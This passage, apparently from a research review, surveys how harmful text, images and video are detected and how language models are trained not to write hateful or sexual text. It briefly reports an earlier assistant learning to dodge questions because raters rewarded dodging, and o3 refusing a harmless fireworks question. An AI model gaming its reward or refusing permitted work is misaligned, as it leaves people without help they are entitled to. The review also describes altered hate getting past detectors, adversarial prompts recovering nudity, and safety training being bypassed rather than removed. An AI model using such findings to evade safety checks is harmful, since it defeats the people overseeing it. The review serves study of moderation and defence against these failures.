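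Telling a model what to look for can help it detect hateful text. *Cracking the Code* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2025) defined six ways in which writers encode hate, and language models given these definitions detected it better in both Chinese and English. The definitions can't supply background knowledge that a model lacks, though, and new codes keep appearing.

#### Hate written by language models

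Most older detectors were trained on posts written by people. *HateBench* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether eight detectors also work on generated text. For the test, the researchers labelled 7,838 texts by six language models about 34 identity groups. One of the detectors, Perspective, had an F1 score of 88% on text from GPT-3.5 but only 62% on text from GPT-4.

False alarms, rather than subtler hate from GPT-4, explain much of the drop. GPT-4 used profanity in 53% of its non-hateful texts, sometimes in enthusiastic praise, compared with 17% for GPT-3.5. Perspective correctly labeled 82% of GPT-3.5's non-hateful texts but only 46% of GPT-4's. Both models are now old, so these figures are weak evidence about current chatbots, but they show that an unchanged detector can become less accurate when the text it judges changes. Shen and colleagues also found that someone who deliberately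 alters hateful text can get most of it past the detectors.

#### Specialist language

A harmful request can look harmless to anyone outside a profession. In finance, a "haircut" is a reduction in an asset's stated value to allow for risk, and hiding one could mislead investors. Choi and colleagues built a test of 2,275 items about finance, medicine and law, and trained a guard model, ExpGuard, for these fields:

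| Classifier | F1, prompts | F1, responses |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective API | 0.3% | 0.6% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 71.1% | 84.2% |
| WildGuard | 84.4% | 77.4% |
| ExpGuard | 93.3% | 92.7% |

The near-zero scores are unsurprising because much of this material is fraud or dangerous advice, which Perspective and OpenAI's classifier were not designed to detect. ExpGuard led partly because its training data came from the same process as the test data. Without the specialist training data, its F1 on prompts fell to 85.3%, close to WildGuard's.

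Some of the labels are debatable too. The dataset labels a question about arbitrage betting as harmful, although Choi and colleagues note that the practice isn't always illegal. Co-authors who worked in banking checked the finance labels, but no professionals checked the others.

#### Languages with little data

Developers now report that their guard models cover many languages, with 17 for PolyGuard and 119 for Qwen3Guard. However, *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) notes that much of the multilingual training data is machine-translated English. Such data can teach a model Tagalog translations of English insults, but not the insults that Tagalog speakers actually use. In one independent test cited in the paper, accuracy was lowest in Tagalog, and implicit hate remained a weakness.

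English results can therefore be misleading. *UbuntuGuard* (2026), a benchmark for African languages, found that every family of guard models it tested scored highest in English. *CREST* (2025) extends coverage with fewer resources by sorting 100 languages into groups of similar ones and training a small classifier on 13 that have plenty of data. This may work well for general threats or sexual content, but local slurs and stereotypes seldom carry over between languages.

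### Can a developer trust the score?

A classifier is well calibrated if its scores match how often it is right. Of all the texts it scores at 0.8, 80% should be harmful. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts texts into bands by score and averages the gaps:

error = Σ (*n*ᵦ / *N*) × |average score in band *b* − share harmful in band *b*|

Here *n*ᵦ is the number of texts in the band and *N* is the total. Suppose a classifier scores 100 texts at 0.8, of which 60 are harmful, and another 100 at 0.6, of which 50 are harmful. The gaps are 0.20 and 0.10, so the error is 0.15.

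*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) measured the calibration and mistakes of six general open-weight models and four guard models on the same set of about 1,400 items. The items came from seven benchmarks and were split about equally between harmful and harmless. All six general models were overconfident, with errors from 0.13 to 0.37.

A correction called temperature scaling reduced those errors by a factor of 2.8 to 6. It converts the probability to log odds, divides by a constant and converts back. With a constant of 4, a score of 0.98 becomes 0.73. A score above 0.5 always stays above 0.5, so temperature scaling makes the scores more accurate as probabilities but doesn't correct any misclassified text.

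Those mistakes differed greatly between models. Llama 3.1 8B flagged 85% of harmless items, while OLMo 2 7B missed 54% of harmful ones, including a statement that disabled children should be kept out of public schools. Yet OLMo had one of the lowest calibration errors, so good calibration does not prove that a filter works.

The four guard models raised fewer false alarms on average than the general models and were better calibrated. But Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of harmful items, and ShieldGemma missed 50.2%, partly because its policy covers only four types of harm. This comparison used small, fairly old general models, so it doesn't contradict Waibl and colleagues' finding that the best general models detect as much as the best guard models.

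Which model is better depends on what each mistake costs. Take 1,000 messages, 50 of them harmful, and apply the error rates that Hu reports:

| Model | False alarms | Misses | Cost if both count equally | Cost if a miss counts ten times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 93 | 27 | 120 | 364 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 258 | 4 | 262 | 296 |

OLMo is cheaper if the two kinds of mistake are equally bad, and Gemma is cheaper if a miss is ten times worse.

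Scores can also help a developer decide which items people should review. When Hu set aside the half of the items with Gemma's lowest confidence scores, Gemma's error rate fell from 17.3% to 8.4%. After the same step, OLMo's error rate was still 24.7%, because it made many of its mistakes with high confidence.

Calibration, like precision, depends on how common harmful text is. Suppose that when half of all texts are harmful, 80% of those scoring 0.8 are harmful, or odds of 4 to 1. If only 1% of real messages are harmful, the odds fall to about 4 to 99, so about 4% of messages with that score are harmful. Developers therefore need to recalibrate a classifier on a labelled sample of their own traffic before they use its scores to block messages or suspend accounts.

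## How do classifiers detect harmful images and video?

Image classifiers find much of the nudity and gore in AI-made pictures, but they do poorly on hateful ones. Classifiers also disagree with each other so much that whether a safety method appears to work can depend on which one is used. Hash matching detects only copies of known pictures, so a filter for newly generated images has to analyse their content.

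### Four ways to classify an image

#### Comparing the image with banned concepts

Stable Diffusion's original filter relies on CLIP, which turns a picture or a phrase into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers that represents its meaning. A photograph of a dog and the word "dog" get similar lists. The filter works like this:

1. Before release, the developers calculate embeddings for about 20 sensitive concepts, such as "nude" and "sex", and set thresholds for them.
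2. When the generator finishes a picture, the filter calculates the picture's embedding.
3. The filter measures how similar that embedding is to each concept's.
4. If any similarity is above its threshold, the software withholds the picture.

The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated:

similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

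In a made-up example with only two numbers per list, the picture is (0.6, 0.8) and the concept is (0.8, 0.6). Both vectors have length 1, and their similarity is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96.

This check is fast, and a developer can add a concept by adding a phrase. But the whole picture gets a single embedding, so a small detail such as a badge on a sleeve may hardly affect it.

#### Finding exposed body parts

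NudeNet is an object detector that draws a box around each body part it recognises, labels the part and gives a confidence score from 0 to 1. The researcher decides which labels count as nudity and sets a threshold, and a picture is flagged if any box with one of those labels scores above it. The boxes show a moderator why the picture was flagged. However, NudeNet doesn't take the setting into account, so it can't distinguish a medical drawing from pornography.

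#### Scoring general inappropriateness

Q16 covers a much wider range of content. It is named after question 16 in a standard questionnaire about datasets, which asks whether the data might be offensive. Q16 also starts from a picture's CLIP embedding, but it compares that embedding with only two others, one for "morally positive" and one for "morally negative". Training adjusts the numbers in these two embeddings, which don't correspond to actual phrases, until they separate example pictures that people rated as good or bad. Q16 then gives a new picture the label of the closer embedding.

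In UnsafeBench, Qu and colleagues matched Q16 to nine of their 11 categories, all except sexual content and spam. Researchers therefore often combine Q16 with NudeNet and count an image as unsafe if either flags it, as Schramowski and colleagues did for *Safe Latent Diffusion*. On UnsafeBench, this combination had an F1 of 66.5%.

#### Judging the image against a written policy

A vision-language model takes a picture and text as input and answers in text. LlavaGuard and ShieldGemma 2 are vision-language models trained for safety checks. They work like the guard models that check chatbots, except that they receive a picture along with the policy.

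LlavaGuard labels an image "safe" or "unsafe" and assigns it one of nine categories, according to *TEA* (Farashah, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a paper on removing nudity from image generators. The label depends on the whole scene, so bare shoulders alone don't necessarily make an image "unsafe".

General vision-language models can also detect unsafe images, but how well they do depends on the wording of the prompt. When Qu and colleagues simply asked GPT-4V, an OpenAI model from 2023, to classify images as safe or unsafe, its F1 was 61%. Adding their definitions raised it to 68%, and telling the model to forget its own definition raised it to 71%. Checking 1,000 images took about 50 minutes and cost about $20. At that price, checking 3 billion images a week would cost $60 million a week, though prices for comparable models have fallen since.

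### Are AI-made images harder to classify?

Most of the older classifiers learned from real photographs. UnsafeBench contains about 5,000 real images and 5,000 AI-made ones, so it can show whether they still work on generated pictures. These are the F1 scores for sexual content:

| Classifier | Real images | AI-made images |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion's filter | 83% | 73% |
| NSFW_Detector | 78% | 68% |
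| NudeNet | 65% | 60% |
| GPT-4V | 87% | 83% |
| InstructBLIP | 80% | 76% |
| LLaVA | 67% | 87% |
| MultiHeaded | 69% | 82% |

Five of the seven classifiers did worse on AI-made images. The mix of safe and unsafe images probably doesn't explain the drops, because F1 tends to rise with the share of unsafe images, and that share was higher overall in the AI-made set (44%, compared with 36%).

Training data explains part of the pattern. MultiHeaded, which was trained only on AI-made images, did better on them. But LLaVA, a general vision-language model, improved even more on AI-made images without any such training.

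Qu and colleagues grouped the misclassified pictures by similarity and found that the AI-made ones often showed nudity in the style of a painting or were grids of four or nine small pictures. The team then trained LLaVA on their own labelled images. The resulting classifier, PerspectiveVision, had the highest overall F1 across six datasets, five of which came from outside UnsafeBench. Developers can therefore reduce the problem by adding generated images to their training data.

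A related task is detecting whether a picture is AI-made, which helps a moderator who suspects that a sexual image of a real person is fake. Giakoumoglou and colleagues found that one detector, SPAI, gave harmless AI-made images an average score of 87.6% but the most extreme ones only 79.9%. None of its training images were explicit. A version trained further on pictures from social media, some of them explicit, averaged 97.3% on the most extreme images.

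### How well do moderation tools work?

Giakoumoglou and colleagues also ran three moderation tools on the 1,500 generated images that people had rated. OpenAI's moderation tool and Amazon Rekognition are commercial services, and ShieldGemma 2 is Google's open-weight model. The table gives precision first and recall second, and counts mild cases as harmful:

| Harm | OpenAI | Rekognition | ShieldGemma 2 |
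|---|---|---|---|
| Violence and gore | 93.4% / 68.6% | 93.7% / 63.4% | 59.3% / 37.2% |
| Sexually explicit | 98.2% / 30.4% | 64.7% / 70.7% | 10.0% / 20.1% |
| Self-harm | 93.3% / 14.9% | 17.5% / 64.9% | 9.4% / 58.5% |
| Hate speech | 3.5% / 4.3% | 100% / 6.8% | 22.4% / 56.0% |
| Harmful stereotypes | 5.2% / 8.2% | 0% / 0% | 9.9% / 31.7% |

OpenAI's tool was almost always right when it flagged an image as sexual, but it missed about 70% of sexual images. Rekognition missed fewer than 30% but raised many more false alarms.

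Some of the misses come from the threshold, which was 0.5 for every tool. Researchers separate this problem from poor scoring with a measure called AUC, the probability that a random harmful image scores higher than a random harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. OpenAI's tool had an AUC of 0.92 for sexual content and 0.95 for self-harm, so it ranked the images well, and a lower threshold would catch many more harmful ones. All three tools had an AUC between 0.46 and 0.49 for stereotypes, so changing the threshold would not fix their detection of stereotypes.

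Recall also depends on how harm is defined. Counting mild cases as safe raised OpenAI's recall for sexual images to 44.4% and Rekognition's to 81.5%. Many of the missed images therefore showed suggestive poses or clothing rather than nudity.

The hate figures are harder to interpret. OpenAI's tool checks only text for hate, and ShieldGemma 2 has no hate category, so the team used each tool's highest score in any category. OpenAI's 4.3% shows that hateful images get through its tool, but the tool was not designed to detect them. Rekognition's perfect precision is based on fewer than 20 flagged images.

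ShieldGemma 2's AUC for sexual content was 0.50, no better than chance, which is surprising because Google built the model to detect such content. Other instructions or settings might give better results. The test included no real photographs, so it can't show whether the tools failed because the images were AI-made.

### What happens when harmful images are rare?

About 12% of the images in that sample were sexual, a far higher share than in most products, so Rekognition's precision would be much lower in ordinary use.

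The false-positive rate is the share of harmless images that a tool flags. Rekognition caught 70.7% of the sample's roughly 184 sexual images, or 130. Since 64.7% of its flags were right, it must have flagged about 201 images, 71 of them wrongly. The sample had about 1,316 images without sexual content, so Rekognition's false-positive rate was 71 / 1,316, or about 5.4%.

Now suppose a service checks 10,000 images, of which 1% are sexual:

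| | Images | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 100 | 71 |
| Not sexual | 9,900 | 534 |
| Total | 10,000 | 605 |

Only 71 of the 605 flags, or about 12%, would be correct. A service that blocked every flagged image would block more than seven harmless images for each sexual one.

The same calculation for OpenAI's tool gives about 30 correct flags and 8 false alarms, a precision of roughly 80%. But that estimate depends on a single false alarm in the whole sample, so the true false-positive rate could be as high as 0.4%, which would lower precision to about 40%.

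Both estimates also assume that ordinary harmless images are as easy to classify as those in the sample, many of which showed gore or hate symbols.

### Why are hateful images and memes so hard?

For hate, the best F1 that Qu and colleagues measured was only 53%, by Q16. GPT-4V had 42%, but the two made different mistakes:

| Classifier | Hateful images missed | Harmless images flagged |
|---|---|---|
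| Q16 | 31% | 17% |
| GPT-4V | 14% | 43% |

GPT-4V's low score came mostly from false alarms. The team had found the harmless images by searching for hateful keywords, which made them unusually difficult, so the false alarm rate would probably be lower on ordinary pictures. Both classifiers missed the same 58 hateful images. Some showed swastika tattoos, and others showed a well-known antisemitic caricature that circulates as a meme and might look like just a badly drawn man to anyone who doesn't know it.

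Harmful memes that combine a picture with a caption are even harder to detect, because both parts can be harmless separately. "Time to call pest control" is an ordinary caption for a photograph of rats, but added to a harmless photograph of a family outside a mosque, it compares Muslims to vermin. A text filter checks only the caption, and a body-part detector would flag nothing in the photograph.

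Hateful Memes, a dataset that Facebook released in 2020, tests whether classifiers can combine a meme's picture with its caption. It pairs many hateful memes with harmless versions that differ only in the picture or only in the caption. A classifier that relies on just one of the two will therefore get some of these pairs wrong. A vision-language model can process both together, but it must also have learned what the combination means to people.

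Even good vision-language models agree with people less about hate than about nudity. Kil, Nam and colleagues (2026), in *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, compared the labels of Qwen3-VL, an open-weight model, with those of 20 people. Both chose among four labels:

| Category | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| Sexual | 93.0% |
| Violence | 90.0% |
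| Hate | 78.6% |
| Harassment | 70.0% |

Each figure comes from about 40 images, so small differences mean little. The order is still plausible because people also agree less about hate than about sex or violence.

### Gathering evidence across video frames

An image classifier that checks a video one frame at a time can miss a threat that becomes clear only over several frames. For example, a video might show a man putting a knife in his coat and later waiting outside a house.

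Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, in *VSG-Safe*, a 2026 paper, address this with scene graphs. A scene graph is a map of what a picture contains. It records things (a man, a knife), their attributes (the knife is hidden) and the relations between them (the man holds the knife). Their method has three steps:

1. Extract content from several frames of the video.
2. Build scene graphs that record the things, attributes and relations in those frames.
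3. Give the graphs to a model designed for graph data, which classifies the video.

The final model can therefore connect the knife in one frame with the house in another. VSG-Safe had an average F1 of 97.62%, and the paper reports that it beat seven other methods by 42.32% on average. The other methods therefore averaged about 55% if that figure means percentage points, or about 69% if it means a relative gain.

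The result is promising, but some of the test videos came from datasets the team built itself. A scene graph can contain only what the software recognises, so if the software records a hate symbol as "a drawing", the final model cannot recover the meaning. Scene graphs also leave out the soundtrack.

### When the detector decides the result

Researchers who try to stop generators from producing nudity usually count how many images NudeNet still flags. Several papers from 2026 show that this count can be badly wrong.

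Farashah and colleagues ran NudeNet and LlavaGuard on the same images from the generator FLUX.1-dev, using three sets of adversarial prompts. They did this before and after applying their own method for removing nudity:

| Prompt set | NudeNet, before | LlavaGuard, before | NudeNet, after | LlavaGuard, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMA | 67.9% | 11.5% | 12.2% | 0.3% |
| Ring-A-Bell | 72.2% | 46.8% | 48.1% | 16.5% |
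| P4D | 58.7% | 20.7% | 13.2% | 0.8% |

On the MMA prompts, NudeNet flagged almost six times as many images as LlavaGuard. The team looked at some of the images that NudeNet still flagged after the removal and found clothed people whose shoulders, midriffs and upper chests had triggered the detector. The team suggests that FLUX's realistic skin may trigger NudeNet more often than older generators' images did. Nobody labelled the full set by hand, so LlavaGuard isn't a perfect standard either, and the true rate could lie between the two figures.

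*VisualErase* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found an even larger gap. The researchers removed nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4, then tried to recover it in 118 cases. NudeNet flagged 36 of them, but a stricter rule found no recognisable nudity in any. NudeNet's false alarms included male torsos, blurred shapes, armour and puppets.

The stricter rule, also automatic, requires LlavaGuard to find with enough confidence that explicit anatomy is recognisable and that the picture as a whole shows a nude. If LlavaGuard's confidence about the anatomy is only moderate, the rule also requires a confident detection by NudeNet. On 83 images that people had labelled, the rule raised no false alarms but missed 4 of the 19 explicit images. At that rate, if there were one explicit image, the rule would miss it 21% of the time, and if there were three, it would miss them all only about 1% of the time.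 The true number among the 118 is therefore probably very small, and far below 36.

The choice of detector also changes which method looks best. This table shows the share of cases in which the same kind of attack recovered nudity:

| Removal method | NudeNet | Stricter rule |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 39.8% |
| ESD | 76.1% | 5.6% |
| VisualErase | 30.5% | 0% |
| STEREO | 25.4% | 0% |
| AdvUnlearn | 23.2% | 0.7% |
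| SalUn | 13.4% | 0% |

VisualErase is worse than three of its rivals by NudeNet's count but ties for first place under the stricter rule. VisualErase's developers also designed that rule, so an independent check would be valuable. The ranking is approximate because the percentages imply that most of the other methods had 142 cases rather than 118.

In *ASCG* (Kil, Park and colleagues, 2026), NudeNet and Qwen3-VL gave conflicting results on whether a safety method worked. On one set of adversarial prompts, NudeNet flagged 64.1% of images from the unprotected generator and 69.7% from the protected one, which suggests the protection didn't help. But Qwen3-VL found full nudity in 43.0% of the unprotected images and 9.9% of the protected ones.

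Much of that disagreement is about partial exposure. Qwen3-VL classified 33.8% of the unprotected images and 47.9% of the protected ones as "partial," which the paper counts as a success. The method often replaced nudity with revealing clothes, which NudeNet tends to flag. That change may be an improvement for an adult art service, but it may not be for a children's app or a photograph of a real person.

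NudeNet can also make a safety method look better than it is. If a method turns a picture into coloured noise, NudeNet detects no body parts and the image counts as safe. In images made with a method called RECE from another set of prompts, Qwen3-VL detected no full nudity, but it classed 45.6% of the images as irrelevant to the prompt. A count of nude images alone would score those irrelevant images as successes.

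### What better evaluation needs

People should label a random sample of each generator's images, including images that the detector passed. Researchers can then measure the detector's errors and correct its count:

true rate = (share flagged − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

If a detector with Rekognition's error rates flagged 10% of a generator's images, the formula would give (0.10 − 0.054) / (0.707 − 0.054), or about 7%. The error rates must come from tests on the same generator's images, because a detector may recognise nudity in one model's style and miss it in another's.

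The sample also needs enough harmful images to estimate recall precisely. The stricter rule in *VisualErase* caught 15 of 19 explicit images, so its true recall could be anywhere from about 54% to 94%. A few hundred explicit images would narrow that range considerably, but raters would also see more disturbing material.

Labels should distinguish full nudity, partial exposure, harmless pictures and ruined ones, as Qwen3-VL's four categories do. Readers with different policies could then decide whether swimwear counts as a failure.

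Replacing NudeNet with a vision-language model doesn't by itself make papers' results comparable. Kil and colleagues also used Qwen3-VL in their work on example-based guidance, where it found full nudity in 33.1% of the unprotected images, rather than 43.0%, for the same generator and prompt set. Different random seeds or instructions might explain the gap. Papers therefore need to report the detector's version, exact instructions and threshold, and to run every method they compare on the same prompts and seeds.

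## How are language models kept from writing harmful text?

Further training is the best-supported way to keep a language model from writing hateful or sexual text, although it seems to suppress the model's ability to write such text rather than remove it. Deleting toxic text from the training data works less well than one might expect, and in some experiments it made models harder to correct later.

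### Filtering the training data

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, measured what filtering gains and costs. They scored web documents with Perspective API, removed those above a chosen toxicity score and trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on the rest. Heavy filtering produced the models that wrote the least toxic text. But these models were also the worst at recognising toxic text, and they answered ordinary questions less well:

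| Documents removed | Training data kept | Change in question-answering score |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.95 | 98% | +0.2 |
| Above 0.9 | 95% | −0.7 |
| Above 0.7 | 86% | −1.2 |
| Above 0.5 | 76% | −2.0 |
| Above 0.3 | 61% | −2.7 |

Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that some of the loss may come from having less text to learn from. That probably does not explain all of it, because a separate filter for writing quality removed more than half of the documents and still slightly improved the answers. Models recognised toxic text best when the team removed the least toxic documents instead.

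A more precise filter may remove fewer useful pages. Mendu and colleagues built a classifier with a separate label for pages that only discuss a harm, so a developer can delete a racist rant but keep a news report about one.

### Can toxic training text help?

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that a model needs some toxic text to learn what toxicity is. They trained several one-billion-parameter models on the same 20 billion tokens of clean web text, plus varying amounts of text from the message board 4chan, which made up between 0% and 25% of each model's training data.

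They then tried to correct the models in several ways. One was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies. Another was activation steering, which shifts the network's internal activity away from a direction associated with toxicity while it writes. The table gives average toxicity, from 0 to 100, on prompts from ToxiGen, a dataset about 13 demographic groups, and from *RealToxicityPrompts* (RTP):

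| Correction | Clean data, ToxiGen | Clean data, RTP | 10% 4chan, ToxiGen | 10% 4chan, RTP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 49.5 | 46.1 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 29.7 | 27.5 | 13.0 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 24.8 | 16.3 | 20.1 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.6 | 7.1 |

Without correction, the model trained on text that included 4chan was more toxic than the model trained on clean text. With each correction in the table, it was the less toxic of the two.

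The proposed explanation is that a network with few toxic examples represents toxicity along a direction it shares with other concepts, so pushing against toxicity disturbs those too. Li and colleagues call this entanglement and define it for a concept *i* as

*E*ᵢ = maxⱼ |*v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ|

where *v*ᵢ is the concept's direction, with length 1, and *j* runs over all the other concepts. A value of 0 means that the concept has a direction of its own, and 1 means that it shares one completely. In a toy network, adding examples of a rare pattern lowered its entanglement. The evidence from the real language models is less direct: simple classifiers that read the network's internal activity recognised toxicity about one percentage point more accurately in the model with the most 4chan text.

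The benefit shrank when 4chan text exceeded about 10% of the data, and strong steering damaged the 4chan model's general language ability more than the clean model's. Ordinary web data already contains some toxic text, so the experiment is stronger evidence against deleting every toxic page than for adding 4chan text.

### Rewriting harmful text instead of deleting it

A third option is to keep the information but change how the text presents it. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) used a language model to rewrite unsafe web pages so that they explained the harm. For example, the model turned the caption of a lynching postcard into a parent's conversation with a child about racism. The team turned the worst pages into example refusals and short moral lessons.

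They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different mixtures and gave them all the same safety training, after which the models complied with almost no harmful requests. The differences appeared only when the team trained the models again, on harmless maths problems:

| Original training data | Harmful requests answered after maths training |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Safest pages only | 43.8% |
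| Safest pages and rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral lessons | 20.0% |

Adding warning tags lowered the rate to 8.4%. The team inserted a tag throughout unsafe passages, so the model learned to predict it near harmful text. When the trained model writes, the software compares several possible continuations and drops the half most likely to lead to the tag.

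The requests included hacking and fraud, so these figures do not isolate the effect on hateful or sexual text. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, used the same data and again found that models trained only on safe text were the least safe before any further training. With ordinary generation, the safest models at that stage had started on the rewritten material 20% or 60% of the way through training. The two teams overlap, so this does not independently confirm the result. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) also rewrites toxic text while trying to preserve its meaning.

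#### Weighing the two positions

Filtering works better against dangerous knowledge than against toxic text. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) found that removing text related to biological threats from training data gave models lasting protection. A model that has never read a technical fact may be unable to supply it, but hateful sentences are mostly made of ordinary words. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) similarly notes that a filtered model has still seen the words that appear in toxic text in other contexts.

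The experiments on toxicity used models far smaller than today's chatbots, so the best proportion of toxic text for a large model is unknown. Their results are still a good reason not to train only on the safest pages when safety training will follow. Filtering makes more sense for a model that people will use without further training, since toxic data makes such a model worse.

Developers still filter training data. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes removing "not safe for work" text before training and then using separate safety training, but it does not report how much the filtering contributed.

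### Training on preferences and principles

The best-known form of further training is learning from human preferences. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used it to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT:

1. People wrote good replies to prompts, and the model trained on about 13,000 examples.
2. People ranked several replies to each of about 33,000 prompts, and a second network, the reward model, learned to predict their rankings.
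3. The language model answered more prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and the software adjusted the language model to earn higher scores.

InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful language. It did not improve significantly on two tests of social bias.

DPO does without the reward model. For each prompt it uses a preferred reply *y*₊ and a rejected reply *y*₋, and minimises

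loss = −log σ(β [log (π(*y*₊) / π₀(*y*₊)) − log (π(*y*₋) / π₀(*y*₋))])

Here π is the probability that the model in training gives a reply, π₀ is the same probability for the original model, β is a constant, and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the preferred reply becomes more likely than it was originally and the rejected reply becomes less likely.

Collecting human preferences requires people to read a great deal of harmful text. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) used about ten written principles in place of human labels for harm. A model answered harmful prompts, criticised each answer using one of the principles and rewrote it, often several times. The team trained a model on the final versions. A model then chose which of two replies better fitted a principle, and these choices replaced human rankings of harm. People still ranked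 replies for helpfulness.

Crowdworkers judged the resulting assistant less harmful than one trained on human labels, at the same level of helpfulness. It was also less evasive than the earlier assistant, which had learned to dodge questions because its raters rewarded dodging. However, the team told the crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless replies, which favoured the new method. Bai and colleagues say they chose the principles in a "fairly ad hoc" way.

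A later method, deliberative alignment, teaches a model to reason about a detailed policy. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) explains how OpenAI used it for its o1 and o3 models. A reasoning model receives a prompt and the relevant policy, then writes out its reasoning and an answer. A second model discards unsafe answers. The model in training learns from the remaining prompts, reasoning and answers without seeing the policy, so it has to learn to apply the rules from memory.

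### From refusals to safe completions

Models trained this way still either complied or refused, depending largely on how suspicious the request sounded. Yuan and colleagues found that o3 refused a question about igniting fireworks but fully answered a differently worded request for the same information. OpenAI therefore changed its training for GPT-5 to judge the reply instead of the user's apparent intent.

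The model learns to choose between a direct answer, a limited answer that leaves out harmful detail, and a refusal that offers alternatives. During training, each reply earns

reward = *h* × *s*

where *h* is helpfulness and *s* is safety, both from 0 to 1. Suppose a user asks for a joke that demeans a religious group. With invented scores, three possible replies would earn:

| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
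|---|---|---|---|
| The hateful joke | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| "I can't help with that" | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| An explanation and a joke about airport queues | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |

Because the two scores are multiplied, no amount of helpfulness can make up for a severe violation, and a bare refusal earns little.

OpenAI tested the change on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. It compared o3 with GPT-5, and two experimental models that differed only in their safety training. GPT-5 gave safe replies more often than o3, by 10 percentage points on malicious prompts and 9 points on ambiguous ones. In the experimental models, the new training improved safety on ambiguous prompts and left it about the same on malicious ones. When the new models failed, their replies tended to be less harmful.

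In the controlled comparison, helpfulness on malicious prompts rose by more than 1 point on a scale from 1 to 4. Part of this gain comes from the scale itself, which gives a bare refusal 1 and a reply with safety advice at least 2. Human reviewers also found the new replies more helpful, but they judged only replies to requests about illegal behaviour. *ALTSTEER* (2026) is more cautious, keeping refusals but steering them towards explanations and constructive alternatives.

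### What does training change inside the model?

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, examined a small model, GPT-2 medium, before and after DPO. They trained a simple classifier to find the direction in the network's activity that best separated toxic from harmless comments, then searched the network for stored vectors that pointed the same way. When active, these vectors made insults and obscenities more likely.

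DPO cut the model's average toxicity score from 0.45 to 0.21 but barely changed the toxic vectors. Many small changes elsewhere made the network activate them less. Lee and colleagues conclude that training had "not removed, but rather bypassed" the ability to write toxic text, and they could easily restore the old behaviour.

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, dispute part of this account. When they set only the most toxic neurons to their post-DPO activity, they reproduced 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2 medium, 17% in Mistral 7B and about 3% in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. Most of the effect came from small shifts across the whole network, including higher activity in neurons that reduce toxicity.

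Their results still support the broader conclusion, because the stored vectors again barely changed. The maths experiment by Maini and colleagues is also consistent with it, since safety training should not have worn off so easily if it had removed the ability to comply.

Other training methods may work differently. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared ordinary training on examples, training on written reasoning and preference training in three models with 8 to 9 billion parameters. Training on reasoning produced a distinct kind of internal refusal in all three models. But no method made refusals robust, preserved general ability and let developers correct behaviour with small edits all at once.

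### Steering the choice of words

Developers can also change how a model chooses each word, without retraining it. Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, used two helper models: a "good" expert trained on harmless comments and a "bad" expert trained on toxic ones. At each step, all three models score the possible next words. The software adds a multiple of the difference between the experts' scores to the main model's scores:

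new score = *z* + α(*z*₊ − *z*₋)

Here *z* is the main model's score, *z*₊ the good expert's and *z*₋ the bad expert's. The constant α sets how strongly the two experts steer the main model. The usual softmax function then converts the new scores into probabilities.

Take the sentence "Our new manager is a complete …", with three possible next words, invented scores and α = 2:

| Word | *z* | *z*₊ | *z*₋ | New score | Probability before | Probability after |
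|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| idiot | 2.0 | 0.5 | 2.5 | −2.0 | 58% | 0.5% |
| mystery | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 21% | 27% |
| professional | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 21% | 73% |

For "idiot", the difference between the experts' scores is −2.0, so its new score is 2.0 + 2 × (−2.0) = −2.0. To keep sentences natural, the software chooses only from words to which the main model already gives a fairly high probability.

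GPT-2 was given 10,000 harmless prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts*, with 25 attempts at each. Steering reduced the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation from 52% to 13%. The steered text was somewhat less predictable to a larger language model, a sign of lower fluency, but human raters judged it equally fluent. The same expert models also worked on a version of GPT-3, and about 650 toxic comments were enough to train a useful pair of experts.

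These results may overstate how well the method works, because the training comments came from a Jigsaw competition and Jigsaw's Perspective API scored the output. The experts also require extra computation for every word, and *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) reports that many languages lack good experts. *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (2026) uses no experts and instead adjusts the numbers that represent the prompt inside the model.

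### Filters as a second layer

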